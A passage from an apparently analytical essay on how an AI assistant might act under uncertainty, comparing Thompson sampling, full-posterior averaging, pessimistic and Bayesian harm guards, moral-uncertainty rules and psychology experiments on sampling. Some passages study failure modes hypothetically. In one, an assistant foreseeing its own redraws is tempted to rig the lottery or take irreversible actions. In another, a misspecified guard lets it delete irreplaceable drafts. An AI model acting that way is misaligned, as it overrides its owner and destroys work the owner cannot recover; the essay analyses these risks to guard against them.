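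Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor. The agent uses Thompson sampling to decide when to defer. It samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true, and defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the sample is misleading, the agent only defers when it didn't need to. Using a sampled hypothesis this way seems much safer than using one to decide whether to delete something.

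Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a class that the designer chooses in advance, some $\beta$ makes it as likely as the designer wants that the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to define the event formally, so the guarantee can cover failures that people would struggle to describe. It lapses for any event that the mentor has already caused. If an owner has ever deleted the only copy of a file, for example, the guarantee no longer covers the agent doing the same.

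The exact calculation is intractable, and a pessimistic agent can miss out on a lot of value. In the imaginary wolves example, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ stays on the road permanently unless a mentor takes the path. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's experiments from 2003, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Like sampling, the rule depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. The agent gives full weight to a small chance of disaster if it is a separate hypothesis inside the set, but averages it away if it is part of a larger hypothesis.

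*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) bounds the probability that an action causes harm, without prescribing how the agent chooses actions. Under Bayesian updating, if the true hypothesis starts with probability $P$, the chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta P$ is at most $\delta$. So if a designer keeps every hypothesis whose probability is above a threshold smaller than $\delta P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set contains the true hypothesis at all times. While it does, the real chance of harm is no greater than the largest chance under any hypothesis in the set.

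In the archive example, each hypothesis started at one third, so for $\delta=5\%$ the threshold has to be below 1 in 60. C now has a probability of 10%, so it is in the set. Deletion is certain to do harm under C, so a guard that used this bound would block the deletion for both a sampling agent and a full-posterior agent.

A weaker version of the bound needs no threshold. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm under it, takes the largest result and divides that by $\delta P$. If evidence had reduced C's probability to 0.4%, the upper bound on the risk of deleting would be 24%, sixty times the agent's own estimate.

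That caution can block more useful actions when the true hypothesis has a low prior probability. If that prior might be as low as one in a million, the threshold for $\delta=5\%$ falls to 1 in 20 million, and a single hypothesis above that level can block a useful action by predicting harm. The designer must also define harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't require.

The guarantee also assumes that each hypothesis gives the right probabilities for the evidence. When the assistant assumed that the owner almost never errs ($\alpha=5$), one deleted folder reduced the probability of C to about 3 in 100,000. If that assumption were correct and C were true, the probability of C would fall that low in at most one in 11,000 cases. But if the owner is as careless as $\alpha=1$ implies, an owner with irreplaceable drafts would delete the folder 12% of the time. A single mistaken deletion would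 then remove C from the set, and the guard would let the assistant delete the drafts.

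## Philosophical arguments on comparison, extreme stakes and consistency

Averaging over hypotheses, or planning for the worst of them, makes sense only if a payoff of 7 under one hypothesis equals a payoff of 7 under another. The payoffs in the archive example were defined on a common scale, but rival accounts of what matters usually don't share one. Philosophers have studied this difficulty as part of the problem of moral uncertainty, in which a person gives some probability to each of several moral theories and must act without knowing which is right. Their main proposals closely match the rules for an AI agent.

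### Ways to act on several moral theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a diner called Kira who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pie, 30% to one that counts the welfare of vertebrates and permits only the linguine, and 10% to one that counts the welfare of all animals and permits only the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a theory that bans pork and permits the linguine or the curry.

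"My Favourite Theory", which Gustafsson and Torpman defended in 2014, follows the single most probable theory, so Kira orders the pie. "My Favourite Option", which is the same as the plurality rule, selects the option most likely to be permissible, so she orders the linguine, at 50%. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, and the rule weights it by the theory's probability, as a full-posterior agent does. Kira's case gives no numbers for choiceworthiness, but Newberry and Ord think this rule would plausibly select the curry, because each of the other two dishes is seriously wrong according to some of her theories.

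Some philosophers also defend sampling. The *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* proposes that a person use a random number to pick a theory, follow it, and draw again when the probabilities change or after a fixed period such as a day. Under this rule, Kira would order the pie 40% of the time.

An agent that uses My Favourite Theory also acts on one hypothesis at a time, but it keeps acting on the same one until the evidence changes the ranking. In the archive case it always deletes, while the sampling agent deletes 60% of the time. The two agents also differ when a hypothesis comes in several versions. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% sure of egoism. Under My Favourite Theory this person follows egoism, because each utilitarian variant has only 9%, while a sampling agent would follow egoism one time in ten.

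Newberry and Ord's own proposal adds bargaining to the lottery. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without the negotiation, this would be sampling. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and options A, B and C are worth 10, 0 and 8 under the first and 0, 10 and 8 under the second. A sampling agent never chooses C, so it averages 5 under either hypothesis. The delegates would all prefer a certain 8 to that lottery, so they vote for C.

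The parliament doesn't save the drafts in the archive, though. The lottery is worth 8.3 under A and 7.3 under B, while compressing for certain is worth 8 and 7. The delegates for A and B therefore refuse to switch to compression, and no other lottery would leave all three groups at least as well off. Newberry and Ord also suggest letting the delegates vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, then choosing the option with the most votes, which in the archive is deletion. The delegates for C could still win the others over with a concession worth slightly more than 0.3 to each on some other decision, so the outcome depends on how many decisions the parliament takes together.

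A person can also divide resources instead of chances. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their confidence in different views. An assistant that did the same would delete 60% of the files. If C is true and the drafts are spread evenly, it would certainly destroy about 60% of them, whereas the sampling agent has a 60% chance of destroying them all. Splitting may suit donations better than manuscripts, because half a donation probably does about half the good, while half a manuscript may be worth nothing.

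### Comparing payoffs across hypotheses

Dividing all of C's payoffs by 100 makes deleting worth −2 under C, compressing 0.07 and sorting 0.05. The sampling agent behaves as before, because compressing is still best under C. The full-posterior agent switches from compressing to deleting, which now has an expected value of 7.6, against 6.9 for compressing. Dividing by anything above 23 has the same effect. Adding a constant to all of C's payoffs changes nothing, since it raises the expected value of every action equally, so the full-posterior agent needs the hypotheses' payoffs to share a unit but not a zero point.

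This is a real advantage for sampling, but it applies only to acting, not to learning. The assistant inferred its probabilities from one deleted folder, assuming that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If C's payoffs are a hundred times smaller, deleting that folder was a minor mistake under C, and its probability under C is 0.495 instead of 0.12. The posterior probability of C is then 0.26 instead of 0.08, and the sampling agent compresses much more often. A designer can prevent this by assuming that the owner takes a hundred times more care per unit of payoff under C, but that is another assumption about how the scales compare.

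The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes three ways to find a common unit. One is to find something that has the same value under every hypothesis. For example, if every hypothesis about the archive's owner puts the same value on an hour of the owner's time, the designer can express all the payoffs in hours. This seems the most promising method for an assistant with a single owner. It works less well for moral theories, because there may be nothing that utilitarians and Kantians value equally.

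On another approach, there is one true scale of moral value, and every theory makes claims about it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this only turns the problem of comparing theories into one of assigning them probabilities. The arguments for utilitarianism equally support a version with every value multiplied by ten, so the probabilities of the two versions are arbitrary. An AI agent that learns from behaviour has slightly more evidence, because an owner who rarely slips may have more at stake, though that owner may simply be careful. In the standard model of human choice, the payoffs appear only multiplied by the reliability parameter $\alpha$, so choices alone can't separate high stakes from high reliability.

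The remaining approach gives every hypothesis equal influence before weighting by probability. Lockhart's version sets the best available action to 1 and the worst to 0 under each hypothesis. In the archive, deleting then scores 0.60, compressing 0.54 and sorting 0.40, so the agent deletes. The method ignores how much larger C's loss was than anything at stake under A or B, which is the one fact that made deletion dangerous. Its ranking can also change when an option nobody would choose is added. If a fourth action, shredding everything, were available and worth −200 under all three hypotheses, it would stretch the scales of A and B, and compressing would beat deleting by 0.99 to 0.89.

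Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose to equalise the variance of each theory's values rather than the range. This also favours deletion if the variance is taken over the archive's three actions. They take it over all possible options instead, so that the result doesn't depend on which actions are available. That requires a way to weight an infinite set of options, and according to the encyclopedia, it isn't obvious that any principled weighting exists.

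*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) argues that, under minimal definitions of a moral theory, the expected value is undefined. This gives little support to sampling, because the paper also concludes that every rule for moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

### Extreme stakes

Even with an agreed scale, one hypothesis can dominate the average. If the archive example also included a hypothesis D, with a probability of one in a million, under which compressing is worth −1 billion and the other actions are worth 0, the expected value of compressing would fall by 1,000, to about −992. The full-posterior agent would sort instead, a seemingly sensible precaution that lowers its expected value by only 1.1 compared with the original choice. But if sorting were also worth −1 billion under D, the agent would delete, accepting a 10% chance of destroying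 the drafts to avoid a one-in-a-million danger.

Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a tiny probability of something good or bad enough can always outweigh a certainty. The simplest defence of such a rule is to add up the losses across many agents. If a million assistants each serve a different owner, and D is true of exactly one of them, then compressing for everyone loses a billion in total, an average of 1,000 per owner. An agent that ignored the risk because it was small for each owner would make a mistake.

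The encyclopedia gives a subtler argument. Suppose an agent can either give a benefit of 1 to one person, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving 1.01 to all of them. The second option seems better because each person has the same chance of benefiting and would get more, yet it almost certainly helps nobody. The usual ways to resist this conclusion also have problems. An agent that ignores small probabilities can build up a large total risk over time, and its choices depend on how finely it divides the outcomes. An agent that caps how much value it recognises will, near the cap, prefer some chance of saving a certain number of lives to a very slightly smaller chance of saving any larger number.

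The case against fanaticism starts with doubts about the numbers. In the example of a million owners, one of them really has the values that D describes. When a learning agent gives D a probability of one in a million, that figure and the loss of a billion are more likely to reflect modelling choices, and an error of a factor of a thousand in either can reverse the decision. Infinite stakes can also leave expected value unable to rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Taken literally, these numbers give lying an expected value of minus infinity. But Doug should also give some probability to the view that letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, so both options have infinitely bad possible results.

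MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since nobody can give zero probability to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both. This is a fair defence against the charge that averaging over values is unusually bad, but it doesn't tell an agent what to do. They also reply that the infinity depends on how the theories are compared. If utilitarianism and absolutism agree about how bad a lie is, rather than about how good it is to save a life, then absolutism makes lives nearly worthless and doesn't make lies infinitely bad. Doug should then lie if he thinks this reading of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 as probable as absolutism.

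A sampling agent draws D once in a million decisions and otherwise acts as if D were false. If D is true, the agent still compresses with a probability of about 0.1, so the expected loss is 100 million. The agent keeps D from dominating its decisions only by nearly ignoring it. That helps if D is an improbable promise, such as a billion for wiping the owner's disk, which the full-posterior agent would do every time, but not if D is a warning. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Beckstead that seems to rule out a fully satisfactory approach to uncertainty. Every approach is either reckless about tiny probabilities, implausibly timid, or intransitive, meaning that it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

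### Fair shares for hypotheses

In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant defends sampling by treating this limited influence as a principle of proportional representation for hypotheses. The analogy is with Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation in which each person averages over their own risks, but the outcome maximises the product of everyone's gains. No one's gain can therefore fall to zero, however much the others would benefit.

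On this view, an agent should average over hypotheses within a group and share influence between groups. Within a group, one hypothesis can lose everything if the total rises. If the agent puts all its hypotheses into one group, the one that assigns the largest values dominates its choices. If it makes the groups too small, it chooses actions in proportion to their value and never really maximises anything. For Garrabrant, where to draw the group boundaries depends on context.

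Two readers of the essay suggested averaging values that are commensurable, meaning they can be traded off on a common scale, and giving each value a share when they aren't. By that test, the archive's three hypotheses should be averaged, because they all concern one owner, who could presumably say how much disk space a lost draft is worth. The readers disagreed about whether one person's different views are commensurable, so the test doesn't settle every case.

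Fairness to a hypothesis may not benefit anyone. If A is false, nobody loses when the agent neglects it. Fair shares make more sense when the hypotheses represent different people, for instance when 60% of an office wants space, 30% wants order and the assistant manages their shared archive. A commenter on the *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* objected that sampling is right less often than following the most likely theory. Exploration can justify that loss because it can improve later choices, but fairness alone doesn't improve them.

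### Sequences that every hypothesis rejects

Suppose the archive's owner is away and could return any day. The owner is equally likely to want the files in cheap storage or in fast storage, where they are now. Having them in the right place on the day of return is worth 10, and each move subtracts 1. An assistant that samples a new hypothesis every morning moves the files about five times in ten days. There is a 99% chance that it moves them at least twice, in which case it would have done better under either hypothesis by reaching the same final place with one move or none. A full-posterior agent leaves the files where they are, because the expected value is 5 for staying and 4 for moving.

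The assistant has a stronger incentive to misbehave if it foresees its own redraws. Another commenter on the sortition proposal observed that on a day devoted to Kantian ethics, rigging the lottery in favour of Kant would seem a good idea. Likewise, an assistant that has drawn cheap storage expects a later draw to reverse its work half the time. Under its current hypothesis, making the move permanent is worth at least 5. Standard sampling algorithms lack this incentive because they don't plan for their own redraws, but adding such foresight would reward irreversible actions.

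Keeping one draw for the whole job prevents the repeated moves but doesn't remove the deeper problem that Gustafsson found in My Favourite Theory. He and Torpman had defended that rule partly because it seemed immune to exploitation through a series of choices. In his later example, applied to the archive, the assistant thinks that space and order are equally likely and expects a message that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. If the message favours space, the assistant can take a bold action worth 5 under space and 1 under order, or a moderate one worth 4 under both. If the message favours order, the bold action is worth 1 under space and 5 under order.

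Under My Favourite Theory, the agent takes a bold action both times. If the owner wants space, the message favours space with probability 0.6, so this policy scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The moderate action always scores 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if the owner wants order.

| Rule | Average if the owner wants space | Average if the owner wants order |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, plurality rule | 3.4 | 3.4 |
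| Sampling, drawing after the message | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Sampling, one draw kept from the start | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Full-posterior agent | 4 | 4 |
| Full-posterior agent, order's payoffs multiplied by 100 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

If the message raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis to less than 0.75, both forms of sampling do worse than the moderate policy whichever hypothesis is true. This result doesn't depend on comparing the scales of space and order, so a defender of sampling can't dismiss it by rejecting such comparisons. Gustafsson shows that the range and variance methods fail in the same way if they rescale the payoffs separately for each choice. He also gives a version in which an independent random event sets the stakes, so the problem doesn't depend on the message changing them.

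One reply is to choose among whole plans at the start. Neither hypothesis favours the plan of being bold both times, so My Favourite Theory would never select it. Gustafsson answers that the agent would then have to ignore moral evidence that arrives later, and that nothing makes the starting moment special. The second objection is weaker for a machine, because its designer can reasonably treat deployment as the start. The first matters more, because an assistant that drew order on Monday and keeps to it after the owner's message favours space is disregarding its owner. A lottery over whole plans can still be worse under every hypothesis than a compromise, as the third row of the table shows.

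Newberry and Ord face the same choice for their parliament. If it makes decisions one at a time, it can produce a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Making all the decisions together avoids this problem, but the single decision becomes too complex to work out. An assistant with a ten-day job may be able to plan everything together.

A full-posterior agent gets the benefit without committing itself in advance. As long as it updates by Bayes' rule and keeps the same exchange rate between hypotheses, the plan that looks best at the start remains best at each later step. The exchange rate in the last row of the table is probably absurd and shifts the agent heavily towards order, but no other plan does better under both hypotheses. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected value may be the best approach available even if the exchange rates are arbitrary. This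 defence is limited at the extremes, where, according to the encyclopedia, agents who accept fanaticism will sometimes give something up to avoid information, or make a series of choices certain to turn out worse than another they could have made.

### Values that no single scale can rank

An owner may care about both space and order but have no rate for trading one against the other. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that utility functions do not represent this possibility, and that researchers should consider using several objectives or rankings that leave some options uncompared. The robot described earlier, which learns several utility functions at once, is one such design.

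MacAskill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps in every coherent way and preferring one option to another only if it has the higher expected value each time. This leaves most decisions intact when the gaps are small, but can leave almost none when they are large. They describe someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, gives 0.01% to a view on which nobody's wellbeing is comparable with anyone else's, and can either save a hundred lives or prevent a stranger's headache. One way of filling the gaps values preventing the headache at a trillion and saving the lives at 1, so the rule doesn't rank saving the lives as better. MacAskill and colleagues respond by rescaling the filled-in theory to have the same variance as utilitarianism. This stops the trillion from dominating but brings back the question of how to weight the possible options.

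A sampling agent saves the hundred lives at least 99.99% of the time without any of this machinery. This is probably the best philosophical argument for sampling a hypothesis about values, because the improbable theory offers no guidance in this case and ignoring it loses very little.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They propose tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't form a single utility function. If they are right, a designer doesn't need to require one consistent ranking of everything an assistant might do. That weakens the argument for a fixed exchange rate, but it doesn't justify moving the same files back and forth for ten days, because that leaves the owner worse off judged by each value separately.

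## Experiments on how people decide from few samples

Picking one hypothesis at random and acting on it is hard to defend philosophically, but psychologists have found that people often behave as if they do this. Some argue that this is rational, because thinking takes time and a quick guess is often nearly as good as a careful one. The argument is strong for everyday choices, but it fails when one of the possibilities is rare and disastrous.

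### Crowds that average and people who don't

In a classic experiment on categories, people study examples of two groups, A and B, and then sort new items. Several rules usually fit the examples. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the correct rule puts red items in A and a 0.4 probability that it puts large items in A. The new items are a small red one and a large blue one. A person who averages over both rules answers A for the red item and B for the blue one. If each person draws one rule and keeps it, 60% give those answers and 40% give the reverse. If each person draws a new rule for every item, 24% put both items in A and 24% put both in B. The two kinds of sampling produce the same totals for each item, so a researcher can tell them apart only by looking at each person's answers together.

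*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a reanalysis by Goodman and others of how more than 100 learners answered seven test items. For each item, the share of learners who answered A almost exactly matched the prediction made by averaging over all possible rules, weighted by probability. But that average poorly predicted any one learner's seven answers, even allowing for random slips. Each learner seemed to have adopted one or a few rules and applied them to all seven items, and more learners adopted the more probable rules.

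People's guesses about everyday quantities show a similar pattern. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, and asked similar questions about films, poems and the reigns of pharaohs. The median answer was close to the best Bayesian estimate. Individual answers were distributed much like the posterior, as if each person had drawn one sample from it.

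Mozer and colleagues pointed out that the spread could also arise if each person remembered only a few cakes and reasoned perfectly from those. Vul and colleagues accept that this is hard to rule out when people give similar answers each time, as they did when asked repeatedly for the price of a diamond ring. But they still think people are mostly reusing earlier samples. A person's two guesses of the same quantity are less alike after a longer delay, and also in people with poorer working memory. Both effects would follow from forgetting an earlier sample but not from holding a fixed, mistaken belief.

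### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

*Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) proposes a rule for how people might keep or replace a sampled hypothesis while holding only one in mind at a time. After each observation $d$, the learner keeps the current hypothesis $h$ with probability $P(d\mid h)$, the probability that $h$ gave to $d$. Otherwise, the learner draws again from the updated posterior. The learner therefore always keeps a hypothesis that predicted the observation with certainty and always drops one that ruled it out.

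The rule makes each learner reluctant to switch, yet across many learners the hypotheses still follow the posterior. If the current hypothesis was drawn with probability $P(h)$, the chance of holding $h$ after the observation is

$$P(h)P(d\mid h)+\big(1-P(d)\big)P(h\mid d)=P(d)P(h\mid d)+\big(1-P(d)\big)P(h\mid d)=P(h\mid d).$$

The first term covers learners who kept $h$, and the second covers those who gave up whatever they held and then drew $h$.

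Bonawitz and colleagues tested the rule on adults and on four- and five-year-olds. They showed participants red and yellow blocks that might light up when they touched each other, and asked what would happen for each pair of colours. The answers showed which of 16 possible theories each participant held. A demonstration with one red and one yellow block then ruled out 12 of the theories. Fifteen children had started with one of the four remaining theories. If they had drawn a new theory from the posterior, about 42% would have switched, but only 2 of the 15 did. Among adults, 3 of 20 switched, compared with a predicted 62%.

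A second experiment, in which the evidence was uncertain, gave less clear results. Red blocks turned on a toy helicopter five times in six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants watched four trials of a block that had lost its coloured cover, and guessed its colour after each one. Adults again tended to keep their hypothesis, but the children's guesses fitted fresh draws better than the reluctant rule. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that children took a repeated question from the same adult as a hint that they had been wrong. When they repeated the experiment with a new adult for every trial, the children's guesses fitted the reluctant rule better. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that a small social cue can change which rule children appear to follow.

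This offers an answer to how long an AI agent should keep a draw. An agent following the children's rule would drop a refuted hypothesis at once instead of waiting for a fixed period to end. In the archive with the silent owner, every hypothesis predicts the same tidy folder with certainty, so the agent would keep its first draw throughout. The proof covers a learner who only watches, as the children did, so it doesn't carry over directly to an agent whose current hypothesis determines what it does and therefore what it sees.

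### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues make the case that deciding from very few samples can be the best policy. Suppose there are two options, and the better-supported one is right with probability $p$. A person draws an odd number $k$ of samples from the posterior and goes with the majority. The chance that the majority favours the better-supported option is

$$q=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j},$$

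and the chance of being right is $qp+(1-q)(1-p)$, because a person who goes against the odds is still sometimes right. At $p=0.7$, one sample gives $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. The last column below averages over all values of $p$ from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely.

| Samples | Chance of being right at $p=0.7$ | Average over all $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (a blind guess) | 50% | 50% |
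| 1 | 58% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71.4% |
| Full posterior | 70% | 75% |

On average, the first sample provides two thirds of the possible gain from thinking. Further samples add little and take time a person could spend on the next decision.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, each sample takes a second, and acting takes five seconds. In four minutes, someone who draws one sample per decision makes 40 decisions and gains 13.3 on average, while someone who draws three makes 30 decisions and gains 12. If acting takes twenty seconds, three samples earn about 10% more than one. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers lose nothing, it can be better not to sample at all. When sampling and acting each take a second, a person who guesses blindly can make 100 decisions in 100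 seconds and get 50 right on average, while a person who draws one sample first has time for only 50 decisions.

Vul and colleagues reach much the same result for choices among up to 32 options, and for people who stop sampling as soon as one option is far enough ahead. They speculate that a ratio near ten is plausible for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds.

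Their argument predicts that people will think harder when more is at stake. They tested this with 25 published studies of probability matching, the habit of choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right. For each study, they calculated how much people would gain by always choosing the likelier option and estimated how many samples would produce the choices people made. The gain and the estimated number of samples were correlated at 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. The estimate assumes that people sample, and nobody observed the samples, so the correlation shows that choices become less random as stakes rise, and only indirectly that people draw more samples.

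Few samples also make a person's judgements inconsistent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, illustrate this with a fairground game in which players try to knock a coconut off a stick. Someone imagines a single throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off. Going by frequency alone, they would conclude that every throw succeeds. A sensible person would hedge, for instance by adding one imaginary case for and one against each outcome. The estimated chance of hitting the coconut is then two thirds, as is the chance of hitting it and knocking it off, and the chance of hitting it without knocking it off is one third. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that hedging is worth this inconsistency because it makes each estimate more accurate. Someone who imagines new throws for each question would usually give inconsistent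 estimates anyway.

### How many samples it takes to notice a disaster

The calculation by Vul and colleagues treats every mistake as equally bad. They acknowledge that it breaks down in Russian roulette, where a player who imagines one possible outcome will usually imagine surviving, because only one of the six chambers holds a bullet.

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu calculated how many samples a person would need to reliably refuse Russian roulette. In their version, surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1 billion. A person samples outcomes in proportion to their probability, averages their values and plays if the average is positive. A single sampled death makes the average hugely negative, so the person plays only if every sample is a survival. With $k$ samples, the chance of that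 is $(5/6)^k$, which falls below 1 in 10,000 only at 51 samples.

Many real dangers are much rarer. Suppose a disaster, such as a fatal crash on a ride without a helmet, has a probability of one in a million. The chance that $k$ samples all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^k$, so a person needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of considering it. With the same loss of a billion, the expected loss from taking the risk is about 1,000, but someone who draws only a handful of samples will take it almost every time.

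The same arithmetic applies to an agent that averages over several draws instead of acting on one. In the archive, hypothesis C has a probability of 0.1, so ten draws miss it 35% of the time, and reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would take 88 draws. With three draws, the assistant would still delete the old material 54% of the time, compared with 60% for a single draw. A designer who replaces the full posterior with a small random sample may therefore believe that the agent is averaging over its uncertainty when the sample has left out the one hypothesis that matters.

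### Drawing the extreme cases more often

The remedy that Lieder and colleagues propose is to draw outcomes according to their importance as well as their probability. Let $\Delta u(o)$ be how much better or worse one action is than the alternative if outcome $o$ occurs. Instead of drawing $o$ with probability $p(o)$, a person draws it with probability

$$\tilde q(o)\propto p(o)\,|\Delta u(o)|.$$

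This over-represents extreme outcomes, so the person then weights each sampled value by $1/|\Delta u(o)|$ when averaging. In Russian roulette, the first sample is now the bullet more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough where ordinary sampling needs 51. For the one-in-a-million disaster, one sample is enough more than 99.8% of the time. The estimates are biased, and those from a single sample greatly exaggerate the danger, but they vary much less between attempts and lead to better decisions.

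Suppose the archive assistant has its original beliefs and chooses only between deleting and compressing. Deleting is better by 2 under A, worse by 1 under B and worse by 207 under C. Multiplying each difference by its hypothesis's probability gives 1.2, 0.3 and 20.7. The assistant samples hypotheses in proportion to these products, so it draws C 93% of the time. It deletes only when it draws A, which now happens 5% of the time instead of 60%. Its chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts falls from 6% to about 0.5%.

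With more draws, the assistant can choose the action that comes out ahead more often. If it drew hypotheses by probability alone, this would amount to the plurality rule, and it would delete. With weighted draws, it would tend to choose the action with the higher expected value, because each hypothesis's share of the draws reflects how much it adds to the difference between the two actions. Weighted sampling therefore approximates the full-posterior agent and has the same problems with comparing payoffs across hypotheses and with extreme stakes.

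To weight its draws exactly, a machine needs the size of the difference under every hypothesis, and once it has those numbers it could just as easily add them up instead of sampling. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people avoid this calculation because extreme experiences leave stronger memories, which come to mind more often. A designer would need a similar shortcut, such as a separate search for hypotheses under which an action does great harm.

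People seem to over-represent extreme events. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had gone through various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found a rank correlation of 0.46 between an event's extremity and how much people overestimated its frequency. People overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159, but slightly underestimated that of headaches. Most of the extreme events were also rare, and people may overestimate the frequency of anything rare. Lieder and colleagues therefore also cite experiments by Madan and others in which extreme and moderate results were equally common. People still remembered the extreme results more readily and overestimated how often they occurred.

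The model also did fairly well at predicting choices between gambles in a public forecasting competition. Its predicted frequencies correlated at 0.88 with people's choices, compared with 0.92 for the best models. It fitted best with ten samples per choice, which is more than the single sample of "one and done" but, without weighting, very unlikely to include a one-in-a-million disaster.

### Rare losses that people still ignore

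In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose when an outcome is both rare and extreme, as a catastrophe is. In their experiment, 250 students chose repeatedly between pairs of doors and saw the points behind both after each choice. In one pair, a safe door always lost 4 points, while a risky door lost 40 points one time in ten and otherwise lost nothing. Both doors lost 4 points on average, so a risk-neutral person who weighed the outcomes correctly would have no preference. By the second half of the experiment, students chose the risky door 79% of the time.

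Mason and colleagues account for most of this with a model in which people recall three past results for each door. Three results from the risky door include no large loss 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), which makes the risky door look better. When the same choice involved gains instead of losses, with a sure gain of 4 against a one-in-ten chance of 40, students took the risky door only 24% of the time, so they neglected rare gains as well.

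Extremity did affect how much students neglected the rare result. For another group, the rare result was 0 and the common one was a gain or loss of 40, so the rare result was no longer the most extreme. These students neglected the rare result even more. When the rare result was also extreme, the bias was smaller by about 12 percentage points in one comparison and 18 in another. The model matched this pattern once Mason and colleagues gave extreme results a small extra chance of being recalled.

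These results provide only weak support for the remedy. With full weighting, people comparing the two doors would think of the loss of 40 and the loss of nothing equally often, because the first is nine times rarer but makes nine times as much difference. They would then choose the risky door about half the time. The students chose it 79% of the time, which is much closer to the prediction for three ordinary samples. A machine that copied human decision-making would probably neglect rare disasters too, at least when it learned about them from experience. People who read the odds instead usually give rare outcomes too much weight.

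### Exploring at random and exploring on purpose

The experiments so far mostly concern how people use what they already believe. Researchers have also asked whether people explore as Thompson sampling does, which matters because efficient exploration is the main theoretical argument for sampling. The usual test is a two-armed bandit, a choice repeated many times between two options with unknown average rewards. Suppose a person's beliefs about the two averages are normal distributions with means $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives the formula for how often a Thompson sampler picks the first option, which in its basic form is

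$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the first option looks better by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the sampler picks it 76% of the time. If both are 0.25, it does so 99.8% of the time. Only the total uncertainty matters, so with two options the sampler never prefers one just because it knows less about it.

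A person who explores on purpose instead adds a bonus to whichever option is more uncertain. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, separated the two strategies by telling 31 people which options were "safe", with a fixed reward, and which were "risky", with a variable one. Pairing a safe option with a risky one shows whether people prefer the uncertain option. Comparing choices between two risky options with choices between two safe ones shows whether people choose more randomly as total uncertainty rises.

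People used both strategies, an uncertainty bonus and Thompson sampling. They leaned towards the risky option when the expected rewards were equal. They also chose more randomly when both options were risky, though this effect was small and not quite statistically significant in the direct comparison. A model that combined the two strategies, taken from earlier work by Gershman, one of the researchers, fitted individual choices better than either strategy alone. It also earned more than either one in simulations.

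Brain scans suggested that deliberate and random exploration depend on different regions at the front of the brain. Tomov and colleagues found the link between one region and deliberate exploration only when they looked at a spot identified in previous work, because it was too weak to show up in a search of the whole brain. They also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the same region changed deliberate exploration but not random exploration.

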